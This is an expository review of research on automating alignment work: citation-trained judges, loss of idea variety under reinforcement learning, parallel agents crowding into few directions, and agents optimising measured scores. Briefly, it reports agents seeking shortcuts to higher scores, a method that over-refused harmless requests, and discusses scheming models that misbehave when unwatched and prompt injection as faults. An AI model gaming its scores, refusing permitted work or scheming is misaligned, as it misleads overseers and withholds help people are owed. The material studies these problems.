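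The dataset paired arXiv papers from the same subfield and a similar date, drawn from 2.1 million published through 2024. In each pair, one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice.

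Accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting a choice as correct only if the model made it in both orders. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The skill carried over to other measures of reception:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
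| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The figure for review scores is less impressive than it looks. Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, so the typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. Telling an excellent submission from a very poor one is much easier than making the choices an alignment team faces.

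They then trained an idea generator, which read a highly cited paper and proposed a follow-up. It wrote eight ideas for each paper, a judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. This judge was a smaller model with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy. The penalty β was only 0.001, so under the tilting formula a consistent preference could eventually grow almost without limit.

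A panel of three other models preferred the trained larger generator's ideas to those of its starting model 81.5% of the time. But training with an untrained judge gave 73.0%, so learning from citations accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. The panel was also asked the same question as the training judge, which paper would have more citations, and nobody carried out the ideas.

### Quality or attention

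One reading of these results is that the judge learned a sense of quality that researchers share. Good work attracts citations, reviewers' approval and interest from online readers, so a model that could recognise it would do better on all three. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance papers, offers some support. A model's verdict on a paper predicted whether a leading journal would publish it, and the useful information lay in the model's judgements of correctness and exposition. The authors' school and earlier publications did not predict publication in that sample. The model was not trained on citations, so the study shows only that such judgements can carry information about quality.

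The other reading is that the judge learned what draws attention. That would also improve all three scores, because reviewers notice fashionable topics too, and the measure of online attention is not meant to capture quality. The judge's written reasoning gives some support to this reading. It chose a technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5 over a paper on information extraction partly because of its "brand power". In another pair, it preferred a report on a new language model to a paper with formally verified proofs. Tong and colleagues count this second choice as a success because the judge made it "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

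Both choices were right as predictions of citations, but they are alarming lessons for an alignment researcher, because much of the most important work may be rigorous and confined to a small subfield. The panel gave similar reasons for preferring the trained generator's ideas. In one case, the winning idea was a change to a reward function that others could easily adopt, and one panel member called it "better-branded".

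Tong and colleagues ran two controls. One used 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer science professor as an author and came from the same subfield and quarter. The other used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

So the improvement cannot come only from recognising a famous professor, a well-known department or a broad popular topic. It could still come from differences between the papers' other authors, or from fashion within a topic, such as a method that everyone is currently using or a memorable name for it. More importantly, the controls hold constant the clues available to the judge but do not change what the label measures. If researchers in a field cite fashionable work more than equally good unfashionable work, a judge trained on those citations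 will learn to favour fashionable work too. Testing the judge on heavily cited papers that later failed to replicate would better show whether it has learned to recognise quality or fashion.

### Doubts about citations

*TastyBench* tried to use citations to measure research taste, but questions whether they are a good measure. The project ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly from summaries that left out the results, even when asked only about citation speed. The papers covered one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations each, which makes them harder to tell apart than the papers in most of Tong and colleagues' pairs.

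The write-up lists several reasons to distrust the measure. Citation speed may reflect the authors' prestige or their access to computing power. The papers are all published successes, so the test cannot show whether a model would recognise a project that will fail. There was also no human comparison. The lack of failed projects matters a great deal for alignment, since an agent with good judgment would spend much of its effort avoiding projects that never become papers.

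Journal decisions are an alternative to citations as a training signal. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to build up, depend on authors' networks and are not available when someone is deciding whether to pursue an idea. They reduced each published paper, drawn from eight social sciences, to its research question and theoretical framing, then trained small models to predict which of four prestige tiers its journal belonged to.

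In management research, where guessing would give 25%, the results were:

| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model, with 4 billion parameters | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of expert editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Average of 11 leading models, no further training | 31.1% |

The models fine-tuned on labelled examples did much better than the reinforcement-learning version. Gong and colleagues suggest that people cannot easily break this kind of judgment into explicit steps. Their result makes it less certain that the usual way of training deep-research agents is the right way to teach research taste, although they tested only one reinforcement-learning set-up.

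A model that predicts a journal's tier better than editors do may not judge research better than they do, because the labels record only where papers appeared. Gong and colleagues warn that models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms. A model trained only on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on newer decisions. They attribute the gap to rising standards, since the model trained on older decisions rated too many papers as exceptional. Changing fashions could also have contributed.

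The method would be hard to copy in alignment research, which has no agreed hierarchy of journals and much of which appears on blogs and forums. Forum votes or review scores could replace journal tiers, but they would reflect the tastes of the voters and reviewers.

### What could correct a lean

The most reliable correction is an experiment that could show the fashionable view is wrong. When an agent's plans lead quickly to measured results, a developer can add those results to the reward, which makes the fourth premise largely false. The premise is much closer to true for conceptual work and for claims about systems that nobody can safely test.

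Experiments also correct fewer of the judge's mistakes when the judge decides which plans to test. Suppose it picks 10 of 100 plans. The results may show that some of the 10 were poor, but not that one of the other 90 would have succeeded. Running a few rejected plans chosen at random would help, though some of them would turn out to be bad ideas.

Using several judges is cheaper. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried it in training, with rubric rewards for medical and scientific questions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against five judges separately and then against pairs of judges. Scores on HealthBench were:

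| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.257 |
| Worst and best single judges | 0.296 and 0.339 |
| Plain average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 |
| The same pair, ignoring outputs on which they disagree strongly | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same pair and weighting, ignoring strong disagreements | 0.364 |

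The method ignores an output by replacing its reward with the group's mean, which gives it an advantage of zero. In the best medical run, this was clearly better than using any single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the score rose only from 0.406 to 0.412, which was not statistically significant. The method also seems sensitive to its settings. In one set of medical runs, ignoring about 5% of outputs raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while ignoring about 2% lowered it to 0.273, which suggests that some of the variation is chance.

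None of these methods removes a bias that the judges share. Suppose two judges favour a fashionable plan by 0.08 and 0.02. Their average bias is 0.05, so with β = 0.02 the plan's probability still rises from 50% to 92%. Averaging removes only the difference between their biases. Ignoring disagreements doesn't help either, because judges with the same bias agree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases remain, and add that their filter may discard a case where one judge correctly raises a safety problem that the others miss. In alignment research, the filter would probably remove the most contested plans, so the agent would learn from plans that no judge objects to.

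How much of the lean the judges share will vary. Thelwall's two models disagreed about some topics, and averaging their scores would reduce such differences. But the two models' average scores for the 15 journals were very closely correlated, and in Alemohammad and colleagues' study of citations, even the best combination of models kept about half of the excess concentration. Gong and colleagues also found that combining fine-tuned models rarely helped.

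Developers can remove some clues before the judge sees them. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of model reviewers, found that they were biased mainly by the prestige of authors' institutions, and it recommends hiding such details. Developers cannot hide a plan's vocabulary or assumptions, because they are part of what the judge has to read.

### Testing one plan in two vocabularies

None of these studies compares how judges treat rival schools of alignment thought. Researchers could test this fairly inexpensively by writing the same plan twice, in the language of two different schools. One version would use the terms of researchers who treat alignment mainly as a machine learning problem and discuss how well good behaviour generalises. The other would use the terms of those who start from threat models and discuss scheming, in which a model hides its aims so that it can pursue them later.

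A plan to check whether a model behaves worse when prompts look less like tests could be written in two versions. One would describe the plan as measuring generalisation from evaluation prompts to realistic ones, and the other as looking for a schemer that misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching. Both would specify the same models, prompts, sample size and statistical analysis.

Researchers from each school would first confirm that both versions of a plan would lead them to run the same experiment. Half the plans should come from each school, since a translated plan may read less naturally than the original. The two versions should also match in length and amount of jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models departed from human judgments of jargon and vagueness more than half the time. As a baseline, the team would also rewrite each plan without changing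 its vocabulary, to measure how much rewriting alone moves the score.

The judge's lean is the average difference between the two versions' scores. If the difference varies between plans with a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of plans needed for an 80% chance of detecting a lean of size d at the usual 5% level is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.15}{d}\right)^2$$

Finding a lean of 0.05 would take about 70 plans, but finding one of 0.01 would take nearly 1,800. The smaller lean is still worth finding, because with β = 0.02 it would raise a plan's probability from 50% to 62%.

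To check the third premise directly, the team could then take a model that uses each vocabulary half the time, train it against the judge and see whether each vocabulary's share changes as the formula predicts. The paired plans could also help to correct the judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes fine-tuning reward models on pairs built to differ in a single feature, but this reduced their average miscalibration by only 6.9%.

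A judge that passed this test might still favour one school's assumptions, because the two versions differ only in wording. Testing for that requires plans that differ in substance, which may not be equally good. The team could have researchers from both schools rate such plans, then compare the judge's ratings with theirs on the plans where the schools disagree. If the judge agreed with the same school nearly every time, training would probably push the agent towards that school's views, but the team still wouldn't know whether that school was right.

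## Loss of variety in research directions

A judge that favours one school of research could push agents towards it, but agents can also lose variety under an impartial judge. A trained model may propose much the same project every time someone asks. Copies of one model working in parallel may crowd into a few projects, even if each copy's choice looks reasonable on its own. Models from different laboratories may also converge, perhaps because developers trained them against similar judges. A laboratory can detect repetition by sampling its own model many times, and crowding by comparing its agents' plans. Convergence between laboratories is harder for any one of them to detect, and it weakens the usual remedy of asking another laboratory's model for a second opinion.

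### How a fair judge can still produce repetition

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) traces repetition to the way GRPO samples answers. Suppose a model asked for an alignment project proposes a better audit 50% of the time, a new interpretability tool 30% of the time and a weak idea 20% of the time. A fair judge gives the audit and the tool a reward of 1 and the weak idea 0. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the audit and the tool each get an advantage of 0.5.

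One might expect training to remove the weak ideas and leave the other two at odds of 5 to 3. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts this. But a group of eight ideas contains four audits and only 2.4 tools on average, and each one raises the internal score from which the model computes that idea's probability. The audit gets more of these increases. In Lochab and colleagues' simplified model, which has no penalty, the expected change in one training step is

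$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{audit}}}{\pi_{\text{tool}}} = \eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_{\text{audit}} - \pi_{\text{tool}})$$

where η is the step size, A⁺ is the advantage that the good ideas share and K is the number of ideas in the group. With η = 0.1, the odds in favour of the audit rise from 1.67 to about 1.81, and the wider gap pushes the next step in the same direction.

Rare ideas can disappear. An idea with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and in the other groups nothing reinforces it. In a toy experiment, Lochab and colleagues started a policy with every correct answer equally likely. GRPO still collapsed the policy onto a single correct answer, which was determined by chance.

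The pressure stops once every idea in a group gets the same reward, but a judge that scores plans from 0 to 100 will rarely give them all the same score. This mechanism could have contributed to the mode collapse Ye and Benton saw in Haiku's experiment plans, although they did not test for it.

### Variety before and after reinforcement learning

Few studies measure the variety of a model's research ideas before and after reinforcement learning. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did so with a small Qwen model that proposed ways to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a small language model with a public leaderboard for such speedups. The Qwen model first learned to imitate past successes. It was then trained using GRPO, with rewards based on a verifier, a second model that predicts whether a change will help.

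The share of ideas in the most common method family rose from 41.5% to 62.1%, and the average number of families among eight ideas fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Checking only the wording would have missed most of this change. In one analysis, vocabulary measures changed by 2–8% during training, while method measures changed by 18–29%.

A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers that ranked pairs of changes correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. After training, the largest family's share was 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% respectively. They argue that a more accurate verifier preserves the current ranking of families more faithfully, so training reinforces the leading family more consistently.

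*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model without a judge, using the measured result of running each idea as the reward. At the start, 51 of the model's 128 ideas for nanoGPT were one of two common changes, and this rose to 119 of 128 after 68 rounds of training. The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. Ideas that failed to run scored zero, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model probably learned to propose simple changes that reliably worked.

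Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, report that training increased variety rather than reducing it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write long-term research proposals from the titles of US government grants. The agent could search, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption, each at several levels of boldness. Its reward included distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. Another model sorted the proposals into seven research types. On a scale where 1 means an even spread across all seven, the untrained model scored 0.738 and the trained agent scored 0.943. Adding a reward for the intermediate steps lowered the trained agent's score to 0.853.

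This is good evidence that a trained agent need not use one type of idea for every topic. It is weaker evidence about repetition within a topic, because the score pools proposals on hundreds of topics, and an agent could score well while giving the same proposal each time it was asked about one of them. The untrained model also wrote its proposals without the agent's search and debate steps, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

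### Nine agents and eleven method families

The clearest measurement of crowding comes from alignment research itself. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on weak-to-strong generalisation. Claude sorted each idea the agents proposed into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. At each step, Wen and colleagues computed the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices:

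$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. The effective number of families, $2^H$, is the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy.

| How nine agents divide | Entropy in bits | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven in one family and two in another | 0.76 | 1.7 |
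| All in one family | 0 | 1 |

The seven-to-two split has only one family fewer than three equal groups but slightly less than half the entropy, because most of the agents are doing the same kind of work.

Wen and colleagues ran one team of agents without research directions and another in which each agent started from a different, loosely worded direction. The undirected agents soon converged on a few types of approach, particularly self-training. The directed team kept its approaches varied, made faster progress and reached a better final score.

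The directed team was bound to start out varied, but it stayed varied even though its agents could read one another's findings and follow whoever was ahead. It is less certain that variety caused the better score, because the list of directions may also have given the agents useful suggestions. A team in which every agent received the whole list would have helped to separate the two effects. With one team of nine in each condition, some of the difference could also be luck. Nobody retrained the agents during the study, so it shows how copies of a finished model behave, not what reinforcement learning did to them.

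### Untrained agents and human researchers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared agents with people on a much larger scale. The study was released in May 2026, and its July version covers 155 research areas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, with areas identified by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. Five agent frameworks, run with five language models, each received five seed papers from an area and had to propose new, high-impact research. The agents produced 219,655 ideas. Tang and Yang did not train any of the models.

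Within an area, the agents' ideas were about 8% less spread out than human papers, with a breadth of 0.554 compared with 0.599. They were also about 21% closer to the seed papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds. The agents' main limitation was therefore that their ideas stayed close to what they had just read. Frameworks that could search for more literature produced ideas somewhat further from the seeds.

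The type of novelty matters more for alignment than either number. About 90% of the ideas used a method absent from the seed papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. An agent like this could propose dozens of better ways to run an honesty evaluation without asking whether the evaluation measures honesty.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human papers came from many teams with different training, data and reading, whereas the agents all began with the same five papers. Tang and Yang also report that the agents' ideas fell in areas of lower scientific impact, but they estimated impact from the citations of neighbouring papers, which only weakly predict a paper's own citations (a correlation of 0.155).

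### Models from different laboratories

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, and found that the most similar answers often came from several different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike. They examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% still passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the convergence. Without a matched set of human answers, it is unclear whether people would converge as much.

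*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for scientific hypotheses. In two natural sciences, 12 models from four providers gave similar hypotheses, and answers from two different models agreed nearly as much as two answers from the same model. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to training on human preferences, which rewards answers close to the consensus.

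Shared judges may be only part of the cause. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used prompting alone to produce the same kind of collapse in base models, which have had no preference training. They conclude that models probably learn the convergence in pretraining and that later training reveals or amplifies it. This fits the toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues, in which the answers began equally likely and chance determined which one won. If every laboratory's model instead starts with a slight preference for the same answer, separate training runs will tend to collapse onto that answer. No one appears to have tested this directly by training models from several developers, first against one shared judge and then against different ones, and comparing how similar their proposals became.

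### When agreement is a good sign

Convergence is sometimes good for a research team. If one direction is clearly best, spreading agents over eight others wastes most of their work. Scientists also abandon failed approaches and gather around successful ones, and a fall in entropy after a breakthrough would be a sign of learning.

But even with a score to guide them, agents don't always converge on the best direction. Wen and colleagues' undirected agents could all see their results and still did worse than the directed team. The model trained on measured rewards settled on two dependable changes while its best results stayed flat. Both suggest agents can converge before they have learned enough to justify it. A score still limits the damage, because a team can try many directions and then move everyone to the best one. Wen and colleagues suggest that, if results alone decide, it is debatable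 whether agents need research taste "or just diversity".

When no experiment will settle a question, agreement between agents reflects their initial beliefs, and no result will correct those beliefs if they are wrong. Nine copies of a model that all recommend the same project provide little more evidence than one copy, though a reader could easily mistake them for nine independent opinions.

Suppose a team has eight agents and four possible directions, only one of which will turn out to matter. The best available judgment gives the favourite a 40% chance and each of the others 20%. If all eight agents work on the favourite, there is a 60% chance that no agent is working on the direction that matters. Assigning two agents to each direction removes that risk. Assigning all eight to the favourite is still better if the problem needs all eight, but not if two can do most of what eight would.

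Spreading alignment research across many directions ensures that someone does the right work, but it doesn't show which work that was. It also lets separate approaches check one another, as when an interpretability tool reveals a deception that an audit missed.

### Keeping several directions open

Assigning directions is the easiest way to prevent crowding, and it has the most direct evidence from alignment research. The assignments should probably stay loose, because when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was skewed towards the same few families, and further sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Requiring more exploration seems less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues barred their agents from writing a paper during the first 48 hours, but let a second agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the agents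 still committed too early.

Giving each agent different papers to read could be a rough form of assignment. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2026) tested this with 45,000 ideas from untrained models. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9% less varied than ideas written without any papers. Pooling ideas from different sets of papers made them 10.2–18.1% more varied under four of five search methods. But the average benefit disappeared in the 2026 versions of the same models, mainly because those models' ideas were more varied to begin with.

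Assignments leave the model itself unchanged, so they do nothing about repetition. For that, developers can reward a whole set of ideas for being varied, but GRPO handles such rewards badly. Suppose a model writes two plans of equal quality, and each earns a bonus if they differ. Both then score the same, so subtracting the mean leaves both advantages at zero, exactly as if the model had written one plan twice. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with K answers in a group, GRPO gives a pairwise bonus only this fraction of its proper weight:

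$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

That is zero for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it is always below a half. The proposed alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group. In tests of open-ended writing, it kept a 9-billion-parameter model's answers varied, while GRPO collapsed in every run.

The effect of a bonus for variety also depends on how the developer measures difference. Wording can stay varied while methods narrow, so a bonus based on vocabulary might teach a model to describe one experiment in eight ways. Zou and colleagues avoid this by labelling each idea's method family. They lower the rewards of families that usually score well, but exempt the best idea in each family. The largest family's share fell to 33.5%, below its level before reinforcement learning. In a commercial recommendation system, at least one of the model's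 top three ideas improved performance 83% of the time, compared with 79% without the reward adjustment, so the extra variety did not appear to make the top ideas worse. The method assumes that a family's usually higher scores reflect a bias that should be removed. If audits really were the most valuable alignment projects, it would still lower the rewards of all but the best audit idea.

Using different judges is the least tested remedy. Averaging several judges' scores gives every model the same target, so a developer who wants variety would do better to train separate models, each against its own judge. One model might then specialise in audits and another in interpretability. This would preserve variety where the judges disagree, but it would not protect directions that all of them undervalue. Introducing a new judge after training cannot restore variety because, as Bisht and colleagues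 point out, re-ranking only reorders the ideas a model has already produced.

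## Rewards from measured experimental results

Some alignment problems don't need a judge because an experiment produces the score. An agent proposes a method, runs it and measures the result, such as how many test questions the resulting model answers correctly. Agents did very well on these problems in 2026, but nobody trained them on the scores. They were already trained models that used the scores to decide what to try next.

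### Weak-to-strong supervision

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed an experiment to resemble people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the best performance they could expect from it.

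The student might simply copy the teacher's mistakes. It might also outperform the teacher, because it already knows a lot about the task and may only need the labels to indicate what people want from it. PGR measures how far it gets:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher's accuracy is 0.60, the ceiling is 0.80 and the student reaches 0.794, the PGR is (0.794 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.97. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Students recovered much less when they predicted which chatbot replies people would prefer.

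The PGR magnifies noise because it divides by a small gap. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. With 2,000 test questions, the standard error of that accuracy would be about 0.9 points, so a PGR of 0.97 would be hard to distinguish from 0.93.

Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels. Researchers have these labels in the experiment, but they would not have them for a system whose work nobody could check. PGR can therefore measure success only on the substitute problem.

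### Nine agents raising one number

Wen and colleagues, whose entropy measurements showed how quickly undirected agents converge, had those agents try to raise PGR. A 4-billion-parameter student model was trained on labels from a half-billion-parameter teacher to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), even the undirected team nearly tripled the human score.

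The agents never saw the correct labels. They trained models, sent predictions to a server and received a PGR. One of their methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's first prediction agrees with the label. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the label and that prediction into a probability for each possible answer, and the student trains on those probabilities. The method then updates its estimates with the trained student's predictions and repeats the process. It achieved a PGR of 0.78.

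The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test data also helped them choose among their own methods, and some of the winning margin may be luck. The comparison with people is uneven too, since the two researchers only tuned existing methods. Results on new data are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to judging answers in mathematics and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves:

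| Method developed on chat data | PGR in mathematics | PGR in code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline. The second method relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

The unreliable-witness method did not clearly work at production scale. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, and performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model for its first guess was too simple. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

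### Repairing ten known faults

Weak-to-strong supervision experiments prepare for a future problem, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had agents work on a current one, reducing ten known faults in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

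Chen and colleagues scored methods for each fault on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three of its benchmarks scores 40%, but one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores 0. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced general ability, although this check could miss moderate losses. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

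For every fault, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on larger models and mostly held up in audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the researchers' proposals on all seven. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

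Good results depended on the choice of benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. In a separate run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner, but it also refused more harmless requests and failed a check that Chen and colleagues had set up in advance.

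Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking for two faults, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse:

| Position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
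| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. Chen and colleagues had only four methods per fault, so they cannot tell whether progress stopped or only slowed in the upper half.

Their most ambitious experiment had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had around 2,400 examples, whereas published training recipes for open-weight models have used hundreds of thousands or more. Training on it raised the early version's alignment score on Petri audits of ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

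This doesn't mean 2,400 examples can replace a company's alignment training. The early version had already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 also optimised the audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they warn that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

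Among agents working on sycophancy without internet access, those with a prepared literature review closed 29.4% of the distance and those without one closed 20.7%. This is at most weak evidence that deep-research skills help with alignment experiments, because each figure comes from one run and repeated runs varied by more than this difference. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, and this did not help. They ran seven teams in each condition, while Wen and colleagues ran one, so the benefit of assigning directions now looks less certain. However, Wen and colleagues assigned loose directions instead of specific ideas.

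### Training on the results

None of these studies used the scores to update the research agents' own weights. The agents recorded what they learned only in their notes and shared forum, so the studies cannot show what a model would learn from training on a measured score.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tried both approaches on two capabilities problems. One was to find a better way of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. A program turned each proposed idea into code, ran it and returned the trained model's accuracy. The baseline method reached 48.0%.

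The first approach was evolutionary search, in which a model with fixed weights reads earlier ideas and their results, then combines the successful ones or proposes something new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a method that reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the other problem, training a small language model quickly, search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

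The second approach, reinforcement learning, narrowed a Qwen model's ideas for the language-model problem to two dependable changes. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round again showed no clear improvement.

The average can rise this way without better ideas, because code that failed to run scored zero. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline of 0.48, increasing the share that ran from 53% to 71% would account for the whole gain. Research depends much more on the best idea than on the average one, so rewarding average performance can train an agent to be dependable when a project needs it to take risks. Early attempts to prevent the narrowing, including a penalty for similar ideas, had no clear benefit.

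The search and reinforcement learning experiments used different models, so the comparison does not show that search is better in general. But it suggests that training on a measured reward can produce a poor researcher even if the reward is accurate for every idea. Agents in both alignment studies sometimes sought shortcuts to a higher score, and training would reinforce any that went unnoticed.

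Wen and colleagues suggest using their agents' logs, which record failures as well as successes, to train future research agents. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, or of reinforcement learning on PGR or audit scores. Collecting enough results may also become harder. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, so testing one repair could take far longer than half an hour.

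### Choosing the number

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Leike, who co-wrote the study, was more cautious in *Alignment is not solved*, conceding that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck.

Bowkis and colleagues regard designing a metric and deciding what its results imply as hard fuzzy tasks themselves, and people still do most of this work. If agents begin to design metrics too, a flaw that reviewers miss in a metric could affect all later research that optimises that metric.

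Judging a PGR result includes considering how the experiment differs from supervising superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues noted two important differences for their experiment. Future models may be much better at imitating people, which would make it easier for them to copy a human supervisor's mistakes. Today's strong models have learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, so their abilities may be unusually easy to bring out. Raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 doesn't resolve either concern, and spending another 800 agent-hours improving the same score wouldn't either.

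*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to write an evaluation and be confident that it tests the right thing. A model can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. In March 2026, Africa predicted that this would not change substantially within 18 months. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the timing may be wrong, but a model's success at raising a given metric is little evidence of whether it can make that judgment.

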